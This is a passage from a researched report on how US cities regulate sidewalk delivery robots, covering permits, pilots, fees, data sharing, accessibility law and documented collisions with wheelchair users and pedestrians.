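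### Where the law stands in late 2026

Section 794 appears to still be in force. It was in the city code in June 2025, unchanged apart from the extra appeal fee, and there is no sign that the Board has repealed it since. Public Works revised its permit form in January 2025, so the department was still prepared to take applications then. The form asks applicants to certify that they comply with section 795, which deals with entertainment events downtown rather than robots.

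In January 2026 Serve was working with San Francisco officials and hoped to launch commercially soon, ABC7 News reported. Under the present law, Public Works can set extra conditions on tests, but it cannot permit commercial service or waive the limits on speed, fleet size and distance from an operator. Serve's robots can reach 11 miles an hour, nearly four times the limit, and would hit much harder at that speed. The company could slow them down, but it could not build a business on three robots with an attendant for each.

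As Farrell predicted, the industry largely went around the city, and the big fleets grew in Los Angeles, Chicago and elsewhere. It's less clear that San Francisco lost much by this. Serve has its headquarters a short drive away in Redwood City, a suburb that had welcomed Starship's robots in 2017, and as Yee hoped, other places have done most of the testing. Supervisors can now study several years of commercial service in other cities before they decide, and San Franciscans don't yet depend on the robots. But Yee's plan works only if other cities collect good records and share them.

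Serve could not launch unless the Board rewrote section 794 or the state acted first. An early draft of the permit scheme exempted robots authorized by state or federal law. Supervisors deleted that exemption, but a California law like Virginia's could still preempt much of section 794.

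## How have other cities permitted, paused or banned the robots?

San Francisco wrote its rules before any company had built up a fleet there. In most other California cities, council members noticed robots already on the sidewalk, and officials then looked for a rule that applied.

Cities usually found that they had no rules for the robots, and they drew different conclusions. In Long Beach, a port city south of Los Angeles, staff told Serve that it needed a business license but that the city had no process for licensing robot delivery, so the company had to stop. Glendale, just north of Los Angeles, also had no ordinance on the robots, but officials reasoned that nothing in the law prohibited them, so the robots stayed. San Jose's transportation department said in May 2026 that it had no authority to regulate the robots yet (Bopp, 2026, *San Jose cyclists may soon have to share bike lanes*).

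### Stopping the robots

Long Beach asked Serve to pause its robots after they had been delivering Uber Eats orders there for several months, the Long Beach Post reported. The company complied, and its spokesperson agreed that the robots did not fit the existing license categories. A few months earlier, a resident had complained about a Serve robot that sounded a siren and flashed red lights when she briefly stood in its way. Three city departments were already working on rules and hoped to start a small pilot later in the year.

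Staff did this without a moratorium or a new ordinance, because there was no license for Serve to apply for. LAist's *Delivery bots* reported in spring 2026 that Serve said it had notified the city before it began operating there, and that city staff were working on recommendations for the council.

Glendale considered a formal moratorium, and several news outlets reported that it had imposed one, but none appears to have taken effect. According to Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*, the council voted 3 to 2 on 31 March 2026 to "bring back" a moratorium, which meant that staff would draft one for a later vote. The report's headline, however, implies that the robots had already been stopped. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* described the moratorium as approved, and the Miami Herald also wrote that the city had imposed one. Serve may have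 added to the confusion by saying that it was disappointed by the decision "to pause operations" and was moving robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles.

Five weeks after the vote, the council had still not passed the moratorium, according to *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands* (Fisher, 2026). Fisher's television crew followed a Serve robot as it made a delivery in downtown Glendale.

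In July the council declined to adopt a moratorium and voted 3 to 2 for a citywide pilot, as Butcher reported in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. Ardy Kassakhian, by then the mayor, and Vartan Gharpetian voted no. Both had been in the March majority, so its third member had either changed sides or wanted only to see a draft.

Some of the objections in March arose because the council knew so little about the robots. Gharpetian asked how many there were and how they had got there. Dan Brotman saw a lot of potential in them but told LAist that the company had never reached out to the council. Serve's chief executive told the Miami Herald that the company always engages officials before entering a city, but CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom* reported that Serve acknowledged catching Glendale's leaders off guard. Perhaps Serve had spoken to someone at city hall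 who did not pass it on.

In July, Kassakhian granted that the robots had some use, but he thought it was the wrong direction for a society to discourage people from leaving home or the office to pick up a meal. He had also worried about the livelihoods of human couriers. Brotman, by contrast, said that replacing a delivery driver with a robot would be a good thing. Ara Najarian, the mayor in March, compared the robots with the typical Uber Eats driver, who he said double-parks, opens the door into traffic and runs across the street.

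Restaurants mostly sided with Najarian. City staff surveyed 38 businesses, and the 13 restaurants that used the robots rated their usefulness at 7.5 out of 10. They praised the robots' reliability and customers' reactions, but reported little effect on staffing or order numbers. If orders hardly changed, the robots were mostly carrying meals that a courier would have carried anyway, and restaurants gained convenience more than extra sales. Several shops that did not use the robots worried about pedestrian safety and crowded sidewalks. The Chamber of Commerce gave lukewarm support, and only for specified areas.

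The threat of a moratorium in Glendale did not stop deliveries for long, if at all. Serve counted more than 17,000 deliveries there while the moratorium was under discussion and 20,000 by the July meeting. But the threat did get the companies to talk to the city. In March, council members did not know who ran the robots. By July, staff had met the operators, and a Serve representative told the council how many local businesses the company served.

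A moratorium can also be hard to pass. On 10 August the council in nearby Culver City debated a 45-day halt on building permits for depots that service driverless cars. The urgency ordinance needed the votes of four-fifths of the council and got two, according to the City of Culver City's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026). If Glendale had needed the same kind of ordinance for its robots, a 3 to 2 majority would have fallen one vote short.

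Some cities do not allow the robots. Kassakhian told his colleagues in March that Burbank and Pasadena, Glendale's neighbors, do not permit them. In November 2024, Pasadena's staff had proposed a one-year pilot with up to 40 robots, according to Pasadena Now's *Pilot program for sidewalk delivery robots scheduled for Municipal Services Commission* (2024). If Kassakhian was right, nothing had come of the proposal 16 months later. Keeping the robots out is the most effective way to control them, and a city of that size probably loses little by it, because its officials can watch what happens in neighboring cities.

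### Pilots and their terms

At the meeting where the depot moratorium failed, the Culver City council approved a one-year pilot for delivery robots 3–0, with two members recused. The vote authorized staff to finalize a user agreement with the companies and a set of operating rules. *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (Martin-Straw, 2026) reported that the city clerk expected the agreement to strongly emphasize limits on what data the companies collect and who else may receive it.

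City staff can presumably revise an agreement of this kind faster than a council can amend an ordinance, and the company has signed the terms. But residents at the council meeting cannot comment on terms that staff have yet to settle. The city's summary describes how the robots typically operate, at under 5 miles an hour and within a two-mile radius, but not what would happen if one went faster.

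By July 2026 Coco and Serve had 35 robots between them in San Jose, and the city's transportation department presented draft rules at an online public meeting, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. Companies would need a one-year permit and would have to remove a robot that froze and blocked a public area "within a reasonable amount of time", a phrase that is open to interpretation. The council was due to consider the plan in September, with permits to follow in late fall or winter.

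The table gives one example of each of the main instruments, and shows how far each had got.

| Instrument | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | San Jose: 5 mph on sidewalks, pedestrian paths and crosswalks | draft, July 2026 |
| Number of robots | Glendale: 25 per company | staff proposal, July 2026 |
| Zone | Pasadena: no robots on a narrow, busy stretch of Colorado Boulevard | staff proposal, November 2024 |
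| Automation | Pasadena: Levels 0 to 3 only at first | staff proposal |
| Fee | Los Angeles: $10,000 a year, or $20,000 above 50 robots | charged, according to a Pasadena staff memo |
| Data | Culver City: restrictions on what companies collect and share | planned for the user agreement, August 2026 |
| Insurance | San Francisco: at least $1 million per occurrence | required of permit applicants |
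| End date | Culver City: one year | approved, August 2026 |
| Revocation | San Jose: fines or loss of the permit | draft, July 2026 |

Most of these rules did not yet apply to anyone when officials described them, so it is too early to know their effects. Some would probably change little. Coco's and Serve's robots already travel at around 5 miles an hour or less much of the time, and San Jose's speed limit would mainly stop Serve from using its top speed of 11 miles an hour.

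Pasadena's proposed automation rule could matter more. Cities borrow a scale on which a person fully controls a Level 0 to 2 robot, a Level 3 robot drives itself under human oversight, and a Level 4 robot works independently within defined conditions. Serve has described its robots as Level 4 since 2022, according to the Miami Herald. The proposal would therefore have required Serve to put more people in charge of its robots than it normally does, or to argue that its remote operators make them Level 3. That would have constrained a business whose costs depend on how much help each robot needs.

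Cities limit the number of robots in different ways. Glendale's staff suggested a cap of 25 per company, which would allow 50 robots with the two companies now operating and 75 if a third arrived. San Francisco caps the citywide total at nine, so new companies cannot raise it. San Jose's draft sets no fixed number but would let officials withhold permits if they decide that "the numbers are getting too high". This would let the city respond to what it sees, but neither companies planning fleets nor residents who think there are already too many robots would know the limit.

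Some people in Glendale and San Jose opposed limiting the robots to zones. Glendale's staff wanted to confine the pilot to part of the city, but council member Alek Bartrosouf objected that all businesses should be able to take part, and the council voted for a citywide pilot. At San Jose's meeting, some people asked the city to let the robots operate beyond downtown. A zone protects pedestrians outside it but denies the service to restaurants there, which gives their owners a reason to complain.

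A pilot's end date is useful only if someone reviews the results before then. West Hollywood has followed up on the pilot it began in 2023. Its council was due to hear an update in December 2025 and consider a permanent ordinance and operating agreements for eligible companies, according to the city's *Consideration of an Ordinance Establishing Regulations for Personal Delivery Devices* (2025).

Los Angeles has been slower to review its rules. It introduced the robots in January 2021, and according to a September 2025 motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2025), the city had not reassessed the outcomes or the fees since it adopted the rules. Eunisses Hernandez, the council member behind the motion, wanted the transportation department to examine the permit structure, the effects on pedestrians and disabled people, and enforcement. By May 2026, Serve alone had 500 robots across 40 Los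 Angeles neighborhoods, up from two neighborhoods in 2023.

Jersey City's pilot also looks much like an ordinary launch. Coco put 20 robots in one neighborhood there in January 2026 and told Redmond (2026, *More self-driving food delivery robots roll into Jersey City*) that community feedback would guide further expansion. Avride had already more than doubled its territory in the city.

Santa Monica, which has allowed the robots since November 2020, offers the best evidence that a permit scheme can run with few complaints. Coco is the only operator and runs 50 to 100 robots. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that Trevor Thomas, who manages the city's program, said complaints were quite rare and were typically about a robot treating somebody "brusquely". This may mean that there are few problems, or that people don't know where to complain.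 Bartrosouf said that Los Angeles ties the robots into its 3-1-1 line for reporting problems to the city, and he hoped Glendale could do the same with its own app.

### Robots in the bike lane

DoorDash wants to use bike lanes. Its robot, Dot, is about five feet tall and can travel in them at up to 20 miles an hour. At that speed a 1.5-mile trip takes four and a half minutes, compared with 18 minutes at San Jose's proposed sidewalk limit, so Dot could serve a much larger area before the food got cold. It would also move some robot traffic from sidewalks to bike lanes, where cyclists would have to share space with it.

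San Jose cyclist Kevin Armstrong told Bopp that bike lanes already had enough obstacles and that he worried about robots getting confused or stuck in them. The city's bicycle and pedestrian committee discussed banning the robots from stopping or parking in the lanes, and requiring hazard lights, audible alerts and good brakes. The July draft would give Dot a one-year trial in the lanes, which the city would extend only if it judged the trial a success. Ramses Madou, a manager in the transportation department, wanted to know whether the robots were affecting cyclists badly and whether they did more good than harm. The city has not yet set numerical thresholds for judging either, such as how many crashes or blocked lanes would count as failure.

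Fremont, a short drive north, approved a Dot pilot in February 2026 without waiting for a new category of permit. DoorDash said the deployment was subject to an encroachment permit, which cities commonly use for work that occupies a public street. The pilot starts with three robots under close human supervision and then allows up to 30 with remote monitoring, according to Tri-City Voice's *DoorDash robots will soon appear in Fremont's downtown* (2026). Dot may travel at up to 15 miles an hour in bike lanes and on roads but only 3 on sidewalks. Fremont invited cyclists to ride alongside the robots in the first phase to see how they reacted. So a city without robot rules can set detailed conditions if it already controls who may occupy the street.

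Dot reached Salt Lake City in November 2026, where DoorDash wants to teach it to handle rain, sleet and snow, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Robot in your bike lane?* (2026). San Jose's trial, if it goes ahead, would at least be designed to answer the city's questions rather than the company's.

### What cities ask for in return

A resident, Nick Wester, wrote in to the San Jose meeting to ask, "what do we get out of this?" Officials had mentioned fewer car trips and easier deliveries of food and medicine for people with limited mobility. Cities have also started asking for money and data.

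Serve pays fees in Los Angeles, Chicago and West Hollywood and told LAist that it was open to similar arrangements elsewhere. The Los Angeles fee is small, according to a Pasadena staff memo reported by Pasadena Now. A company with 50 robots pays $200 a year for each. If the Los Angeles permit covered all 500 of Serve's robots in the area, Serve would pay $40 a year for each. The company with the most robots on the sidewalk therefore pays the least per robot, and the fee does not appear to have discouraged companies from expanding.

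Los Angeles is considering a charge for each trip instead. The charge would grow with use, but it would not fully address Hernandez's complaint that companies had begun to sell advertising on the robots without giving the city a share. A robot can display an advertisement without making a trip, for example while it waits outside a restaurant. A daily charge for each robot on the street would address her complaint better and give companies a reason not to leave idle machines out. Bartrosouf wanted Glendale to go beyond recovering its costs and take a share of the revenue.

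Cities could spend some of the fees on sidewalk repairs. Camron Bridgford of the consultancy Cityfi, who worked on a four-city robot pilot in 2021, told Next City that missing sidewalks, poor curb ramps and bad maintenance had been the biggest barriers. Residents asked her why the city was worrying about robots when their children could not walk safely to school. Repairs would help both the robots and the children, so companies could easily support them. However, the Los Angeles fee is $20,000 a year per company, which would not repair much.

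Companies may find it cheaper to give cities data than money. A delivery robot already measures its surroundings to drive, so it could also report broken paving and narrow passages. Next City found that sidewalk robot companies had been more willing to share data with cities than driverless car companies such as Waymo, and that Washington, D.C. and West Hollywood were working with the robot companies to track sidewalk problems. Washington has issued permits to Serve, Coco and Robot.com (formerly Kiwibot), according to DDOT's *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices*.

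A study at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, shows some of what such data can contain. In *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses*, Tong, Simoni and colleagues (2025) sent a small robot with a depth camera, lidar and precise GPS around the campus 101 times over six months. Software detected pedestrians and identified the sidewalk in the camera's images, so the researchers could calculate the sidewalk's width. They also recorded unevenness, crowding and walking speed. People walked more slowly and less steadily where the sidewalk was narrow, uneven or crowded, and the robot's own speed closely followed theirs.

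The measurements are feasible with fairly ordinary sensors, but it is unclear whether a city would gain much from them. The study did not test whether the readings would save inspectors work or lead to repairs. Its robot weighed 6.5 kilograms, a fraction of the weight of a commercial machine, and a person drove it on a small campus network.

Commercial data would also be uneven, because robots go where restaurants and customers are. They would measure a busy shopping street hundreds of times a week but might never measure a residential block with no restaurants. Companies also have good reason to route their robots around the worst sidewalks, which are the ones repair crews most need to hear about.

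Los Angeles does not know how useful the robots' data would be either. In October 2025 a council committee asked for a report on whether the data could support the city's infrastructure records. In June the Los Angeles City Council's *Adopted Budget Recommendation* (2026) instructed the Bureau of Engineering to report on the same idea and on any savings. The bureau could get a fair answer cheaply by sending inspectors to measure a few dozen blocks that the robots use and comparing the results with the robots' data.

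Such a deal need not conflict with Culver City's wish to restrict data collection. The Stockholm robot converted its video into anonymous measurements as it drove and stored no raw images, to comply with European privacy law. San Francisco requires companies to hand over the photographs their robots take. A city that wants to know how wide its sidewalks are could ask companies for only those measurements.

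## What happens when a robot blocks a wheelchair user?

Sidewalk width matters most to people who cannot step around obstacles. Someone on foot can get past a stopped robot by turning sideways or walking on the grass. A wheelchair user often can do neither, and may have to take a long detour or wait in the road. Two of the best-documented cases occurred in Pittsburgh in 2019 and West Hollywood, California, in 2025.

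### Pittsburgh, 2019

Starship began testing about 25 robots around the University of Pittsburgh in October 2019. On 21 October Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in chemical engineering who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street, when she saw a robot stopped on the curb ramp ahead of her. It did not cross with the other pedestrians or move when she reached it. The light turned green for traffic while she was still in the road, she wrote in an essay excerpted by the National Center on Disability and Journalism. She got out of the road by climbing the curb beside the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway up.

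Ackerman described the encounter on Twitter, and about two hours later the university announced a pause in the testing (Martines, 2019, *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard*). Starship apologized the next morning and said it did not intend its robots to wait on ramps. By that night it had reviewed the footage from the robot's camera and issued a new statement without the apology. The company was glad to see that she had traveled "past the robot without stopping", according to The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident*.

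Ackerman told the paper that she did get past the robot, by moving to the side and reaching the sidewalk partly over the sloped part of the curb. She said that by "trapped" she meant having to change her path. She argued that how long it took was irrelevant because the robot should not have been there.

Both accounts can be true, because a wheelchair user who panics and keeps moving over the edge of a curb would look much the same on video as one who had no trouble. The footage showed that she had not stopped, but her complaint was that the robot was on the ramp. Starship held the recording, so readers mostly had to rely on the company's description of it.

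Other wheelchair users had run into the same problem. Alisa Grishman, who founded a local access group, told Martines that she had once been stuck behind a Starship robot on a curb ramp for three light cycles, probably three to six minutes. Heather Tomko, a researcher at the university, followed a robot along a sidewalk, unable to pass it. Starship did not answer when Martines asked how many such complaints it had received.

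The Pitt News reported that testing resumed that Friday with human supervision restored. Starship had changed its map of the intersection so that robots left more room, and it promised to review other campus crossings. By January 2020 the university had declared the service operational, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

Unfortunately, nobody made the fix before the launch, though it took only a few days. The city had required Starship to meet with a local accessibility program before it would issue the permit. Those meetings opened a line of communication, but they evidently did not include a test of a robot and a wheelchair at the same curb ramp.

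### West Hollywood, 2025

Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter home from a medical procedure on 12 September 2025 when he met a Serve robot. He told the media company Storyful that it kept moving into his path as he tried to pass. When he got by, it cut him off and stopped, and his scooter hit the back of it. "Then it backed into me," he said, in an account quoted by ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025).

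Chaney filmed the encounter, and the video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). Serve acknowledged that the robot was at fault, expressed regret and promised improvements. The robot's software tries to predict where pedestrians are going so that the robot can give way, but in this case it steered the robot into Chaney's path. The robot then sensed a person close by and stopped completely, which Serve calls its fail-safe state. Serve's published explanation did not address Chaney's claim that the robot had reversed into him.

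The first part of this failure also happens when two people meet in a corridor and twice step to the same side, but people sort it out with a glance or a word. The second part is more particular to robots. Stopping is a natural response to any doubt because a stopped robot cannot run anybody over, but Chaney was already accelerating into the gap, and the stop put a heavy object in front of him. He reported that his scooter had been malfunctioning ever since.

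Chaney also received death threats, and online commenters accused him of staging the collision for money. He had asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. By the summer of 2026, Michele Lee, a wheelchair user, was the company's senior manager for public policy and accessibility. In *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone*, Lee described testing new sounds and lights on the robots as part of her job. It is unclear whether Chaney's video had anything to do with her work.

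Serve admitted fault in some detail after millions of people had seen the video, while Starship, the only party with footage of its incident, withdrew its apology. Two cases are too few to show that public access to the footage explains the difference, but a disabled pedestrian who has trouble with a robot would be wise to film it.

### Blind pedestrians

Blind people face a different problem, because they may not know that the object in front of them is a robot, or whether it is about to move. Haben Girma, who is deafblind and walks with a guide dog, describes one encounter in *The robots occupying our sidewalks* (Girma, 2020). She passed a Starship robot in Mountain View, California, stopped about ten feet further on and turned around to see what it would do. It halted about a foot from the nose of her dog, Mylo, and stayed there. Mylo tensed, then sat down. Girma waited for the robot to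 back up, and when it didn't, she walked around it.

She pointed out that she could do this because she has full use of her legs. Someone who is blind and also uses a wheelchair would have had a much harder time.

Starship usually responds by pointing to how calmly guide dogs react to its robots. The World Economic Forum's *Guide dogs respond better than many humans to autonomous robots* (2019) described a trial that the company ran with the British charity Guide Dogs, in which dogs met the robots on ordinary outings. Two more guide dogs were unbothered when Starship took a robot to a society for the blind in Sheffield in 2026. Girma's account mostly agrees, since Mylo was soon calm. But even when the dog is calm, its owner still has to work out what has happened and find a way around the robot.

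White canes are harder for the robots. Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) explains that the robots avoid people and obstacles but cannot yet reliably recognize a cane, which they would need to do to announce themselves to the person holding it. Starship has also replaced a pale yellow flag with a bright orange one and makes its robots hum as they travel. Serve's robots also emit sounds, and carry a customer service number in braille. The sounds would be no use to Girma, and she could read the braille only after finding the robot and feeling for the label.

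The most favorable account from a blind or low-vision pedestrian comes from Veronica Lewis, who has low vision and used a cane on a campus with Starship robots. She wrote in Veronica With Four Eyes' *Campus Delivery Robots* that none of them ever blocked anything for more than a minute or two. When one was on the curb ramp, she took it as a sign that it was not safe to cross, or used her cane to step onto the curb beside it. This is a sensible routine, but a wheelchair user could not follow it because it involves stepping onto the curb.

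### Why a minute matters

US accessibility standards require walking surfaces to have a clear width of at least 36 inches, according to Corada's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design Pocket Guide*. The width may drop to 32 inches for a stretch of no more than 24 inches, such as at a doorway. Most wheelchairs are around 25 inches wide, and the remaining space leaves room for hands, elbows and imperfect steering.

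The U.S. Access Board's (2023) newer guidelines for public streets set the minimum sidewalk width at 48 inches. California's building code already uses the same width (Corada, *11B-403.5.1 Clear width*).

The table gives the space left beside a robot that keeps as close as possible to one edge. The Starship robot is about 22 inches wide. Roxo, a robot that FedEx tested, is 28 inches wide, and Pennsylvania allows robots up to 32 inches wide.

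| Sidewalk | Beside a Starship robot | Beside Roxo | Beside the widest robot Pennsylvania allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 inches | 26 inches | 20 inches | 16 inches |
| 60 inches | 38 inches | 32 inches | 28 inches |
| 72 inches | 50 inches | 44 inches | 40 inches |

On a 48-inch sidewalk, a wheelchair cannot reasonably pass any of these robots. On a 60-inch sidewalk, it can pass the Starship robot, but the clearance exceeds the standard by less than two inches. The 32 inches beside Roxo does not meet the doorway exception, which covers narrow stretches no more than two feet long, because Roxo is about three feet long.

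A wheelchair user has the most room to pass when a robot keeps to one side of the sidewalk. A Starship robot that stops in the middle of a 72-inch sidewalk leaves about 25 inches on each side, which is too narrow for a wheelchair. The sidewalk would have to be almost eight feet wide to leave 36 inches on each side. San Francisco's six-foot rule therefore gives enough room only if the robot keeps to one side.

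Two wheelchair users who meet on a 48-inch sidewalk cannot pass each other. Both the existing standards and the U.S. Access Board's guidelines therefore require a wider passing space at least every 200 feet on routes narrower than 60 inches. One of the two people backs up to the last passing space. If a robot does not back up, the wheelchair user has to, possibly for most of those 200 feet and without a clear view behind. The wheelchair user may not be able to turn around, because that usually takes a circle about 60 inches across.

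Several robots together are a worse obstacle than one. On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots filling a sidewalk near their station. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that a deployment error had made them all reroute at once, and that Coco apologized. Someone in a wheelchair would probably have had to turn back.

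A wheelchair user usually has no way around a robot on a curb ramp. Existing standards allow ramps as narrow as 36 inches, and a Starship robot on a ramp that narrow leaves about 14 inches. A robot and a wheelchair user crossing in opposite directions on the same signal tend to meet there. If the robot pauses, perhaps while a remote operator checks the road, it blocks the spot the wheelchair user needs to reach. Moving the robot back a few inches isn't enough, because a wheelchair also needs room at the top of the ramp.

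Crossing four lanes takes about 13 seconds at the walking speed that American traffic engineers assume. A robot that stops for one minute is a minor nuisance on an open sidewalk, but if it blocks the ramp at the far curb, it can leave a wheelchair user waiting in the road for several times as long as the crossing should take.

### What disability law requires

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) has separate rules for governments and private businesses. Title II prohibits state and local governments from excluding disabled people from their services. In a case against Sacramento, a federal appeals court held in 2002 that sidewalks are one of these services. Cities have to install curb ramps when they build or substantially alter streets, and they have to keep accessible features in working order. The rules allow temporary interruptions for maintenance and repairs, which do not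 include a robot waiting for a green light.

The width standards mostly govern what a city builds, so a 48-inch sidewalk meets them even when a robot is standing on it. The Access Board's guidelines would do little to change this, and they become mandatory only when other federal agencies adopt them. The Justice Department, whose rules cover most city sidewalks, does not appear to have adopted them yet.

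Companies come under Title III of the ADA, which covers businesses that run "places of public accommodation", such as restaurants and shops. A disabled customer probably has a stronger claim than a bystander. Girma could not use Starship's app with VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, and she noted that advocates had already applied the ADA to Netflix's streaming and Domino's online ordering. A bystander's claim is harder to fit into the law because the bystander isn't trying to buy anything and the company doesn't own the sidewalk. Serve Robotics' *Our commitments to accessibility* calls ADA compliance "table stakes" but doesn't specify what the company thinks the Act requires when a robot meets a bystander.

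No US court appears to have decided whether a company violates the ADA when its robot blocks a ramp, how long the blockage would have to last, or whether a city is responsible for blockages by robots that it permitted. The question of city responsibility would be especially difficult in Pennsylvania, where cities have a federal duty to keep their sidewalks accessible but no power under state law to cap the number of robots. Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict, but someone would have to show that they do. Until then, Pennsylvania's cities could try using their power to ban robots from hazardous places. A 48-inch sidewalk next to fast traffic seems like a good candidate for a ban, because a robot and a wheelchair cannot pass each other there.

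State laws that give delivery robots the legal status of pedestrians do not seem to give them rights under the ADA. *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with officials, disabled residents and companies in Pittsburgh and Seattle, argues that they do, including the right to sue property owners over badly kept sidewalks. But the ADA protects people with disabilities, and a state cannot extend a federal right to a machine by redefining a word in its traffic code.

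### What disabled people asked for

In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, and eight roboticists, half from industry and half from universities. They then held four video workshops, each pairing a disabled person with a roboticist to invent a robot together.

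The 15 disabled participants watched a video of a delivery robot and looked at pictures that varied its size, speed, distance and signals. All of them worried about losing scarce sidewalk space. Several expected to back up and leave the sidewalk to let a robot pass. Others would try the grass, though one man noted that his wheelchair could sink into it. Fourteen of the 15 reacted badly to a picture of several robots together.

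The participants disagreed on the ideal size for a robot. A small one takes up less room, but a wheelchair user may not spot it from a distance, and one participant preferred a taller machine because she could at least touch the top of it. Three participants objected to robots that stop to let people pass, because one might stop right in the wheelchair's path, much as happened to Chaney two years later.

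All 15 participants wanted the robots to communicate, and nine wanted them to announce themselves when turning or approaching. Participants also wanted to be able to order a robot off the sidewalk by voice or with a button, and to reach a human operator when it malfunctioned. Twelve wanted to talk with governments and companies about the robots.

The roboticists from industry explained why little of this exists. One described an employer that always began with "high impact, low effort tasks" and measured impact by the number of people affected, which gave disabled people low priority. Another said that many start-ups would run out of money before building their first robot if they went through proper compliance. Companies therefore tended to deal with accessibility after something had gone wrong, when changes to the hardware cost more. The roboticists suggested rules that go beyond weight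 and speed, including a limit on how many robots may use one road. They also suggested requiring a robot to change its route when it detects people approaching a curb ramp, a rule that would have applied on Forbes Avenue.

None of the four workshop designs was a delivery robot like those now on the streets. One pair designed a cart that carries its user's belongings, adjusts its height and parks itself out of the way. Another designed a shopping cart arm that fetches groceries from high shelves. The other two designs were a robot guide that escorts people over crosswalks and alerts cars, and a sidewalk snow plow that can also pull out a stuck wheelchair.

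In the grocery workshop, the roboticist admitted that a robot would be much slower than a human helper. His partner, who needs about 20 minutes to collect five items with someone's help, didn't mind if the robot took three times as long, because she disliked imposing on people.

The study is better at revealing needs than at measuring them, because participants imagined encounters from pictures. The researchers also noted that other work has found people reluctant to talk to robots in public. A talking robot that suits a wheelchair user might confuse a blind pedestrian who is listening for traffic. The next step is to test the proposals on real sidewalks with both groups present.

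### Do the robots make things better or worse?

Companies say their robots yield to wheelchair users. Starship's robots now recognize wheelchairs, become more cautious around them and get additional human oversight. When one meets a wheelchair on a narrow path, it announces that a human operator is taking over and reverses out of the way. This procedure is much better than anything Ackerman encountered in 2019, but it needs a working connection and an available remote operator. Serve promises that its robots will yield or pull off the sidewalk "rather than requiring anyone to move", but it is unclear where a robot would go on a sidewalk between a wall and a high curb.

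Neither company's account of its procedures includes figures on how often they work. These should be easy to produce, since a robot that can recognize wheelchairs can also count them. Each company could publish how many wheelchair users its robots met in a year and how often the person had to stop, reverse or leave the sidewalk.

Another reply, very probably true, is that parked scooters and trash bins block more sidewalks than robots do. Ilkka Pirttimaa, who built the BlindSquare navigation app for blind people, told Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, that e-scooters are silent, fast and often badly parked, which makes blind people afraid to use some sidewalks. Wheelchair users complain about scooters too. One 2026 report on Austin 311's *Shared Micromobility* page was about a rental scooter that blocked the way. When Chaney's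 collision came up at a City of West Hollywood board meeting, another member brought up the trouble caused by tree roots, hedges, scooters and fire hydrants. A toppled scooter may lie on the sidewalk for hours, whereas most robots move on within a minute or two.

A 72-inch sidewalk with a 24-inch-wide bin on it still has 48 inches free, which is plenty for a wheelchair, but only 26 inches remain if a Starship robot stops beside the bin. So robots do the most harm on sidewalks that other things have already narrowed, and those are common. Lee cites a National League of Cities figure that 48% of American sidewalks and 65% of curb ramps are not fully accessible to people with mobility problems.

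Robots could also help with the other obstacles. In April 2026 Coco began sending reports of hazards its robots detect to BlindSquare, which warns users aloud about 10 meters before they reach one. A fallen scooter might stay on the map for six hours and construction work for a week, unless a passing robot or a user reports a change. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, says the company's data showed that new ramps at just three places would connect the whole Venice neighborhood of Los Angeles for wheelchair users, and that the city installed them. That is the best evidence so far that the robots can improve a sidewalk for disabled people. Coco could also put its own stopped robots on the BlindSquare map, since it always knows where they are.

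Companies also point to their disabled customers. Starship reports that 25% of its regular UK customers are disabled or live with someone who is, and takes this as a sign that it is getting something right. However, official surveys count about a quarter of the British population as disabled, so the share who are disabled or live with a disabled person must be higher. The figure shows that disabled people use the service, but not that it serves them especially well.

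Some disabled people like robot delivery. Lewis had robots come to a fixed spot behind her dormitory, where she could pick out the white machine against the brick, and 12 of the 15 disabled people in the Carnegie Mellon study were interested in using delivery robots. Lee argues that reliable delivery is closer to a necessity than a convenience for people who struggle to get to a shop. But customers have to fetch the food from the robot themselves. Tomko wanted the convenience but could not have used a Starship robot because of her height in the wheelchair. A human courier can climb the steps and hand over the food, so a robot may well be the worse option for the people who most need delivery.

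## What other harm have the robots caused, and who answers for it?

Disabled pedestrians have given the fullest accounts of robots getting in the way, but the worst documented injuries were to a parking attendant, a cyclist and the passengers of a city bus. No robot appears to have killed anyone. Almost everyone hurt was a bystander who had no agreement with the company involved and had to work out whom to hold responsible.

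### Injuries

On 22 September 2023 Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, let a Starship robot pass and then walked on behind it. The robot reversed and knocked her down. It drove a short distance away, then reversed towards her again while she was on the ground, according to the police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. A Starship employee asked the police for her details so he could offer her the company's insurance information and promo codes. Video confirmed her account, and she reported lower back pain and a four-inch cut on her arm, according to a Verge article reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies Delivery Robot Reportedly Injures Arizona State University Employee* (2024).

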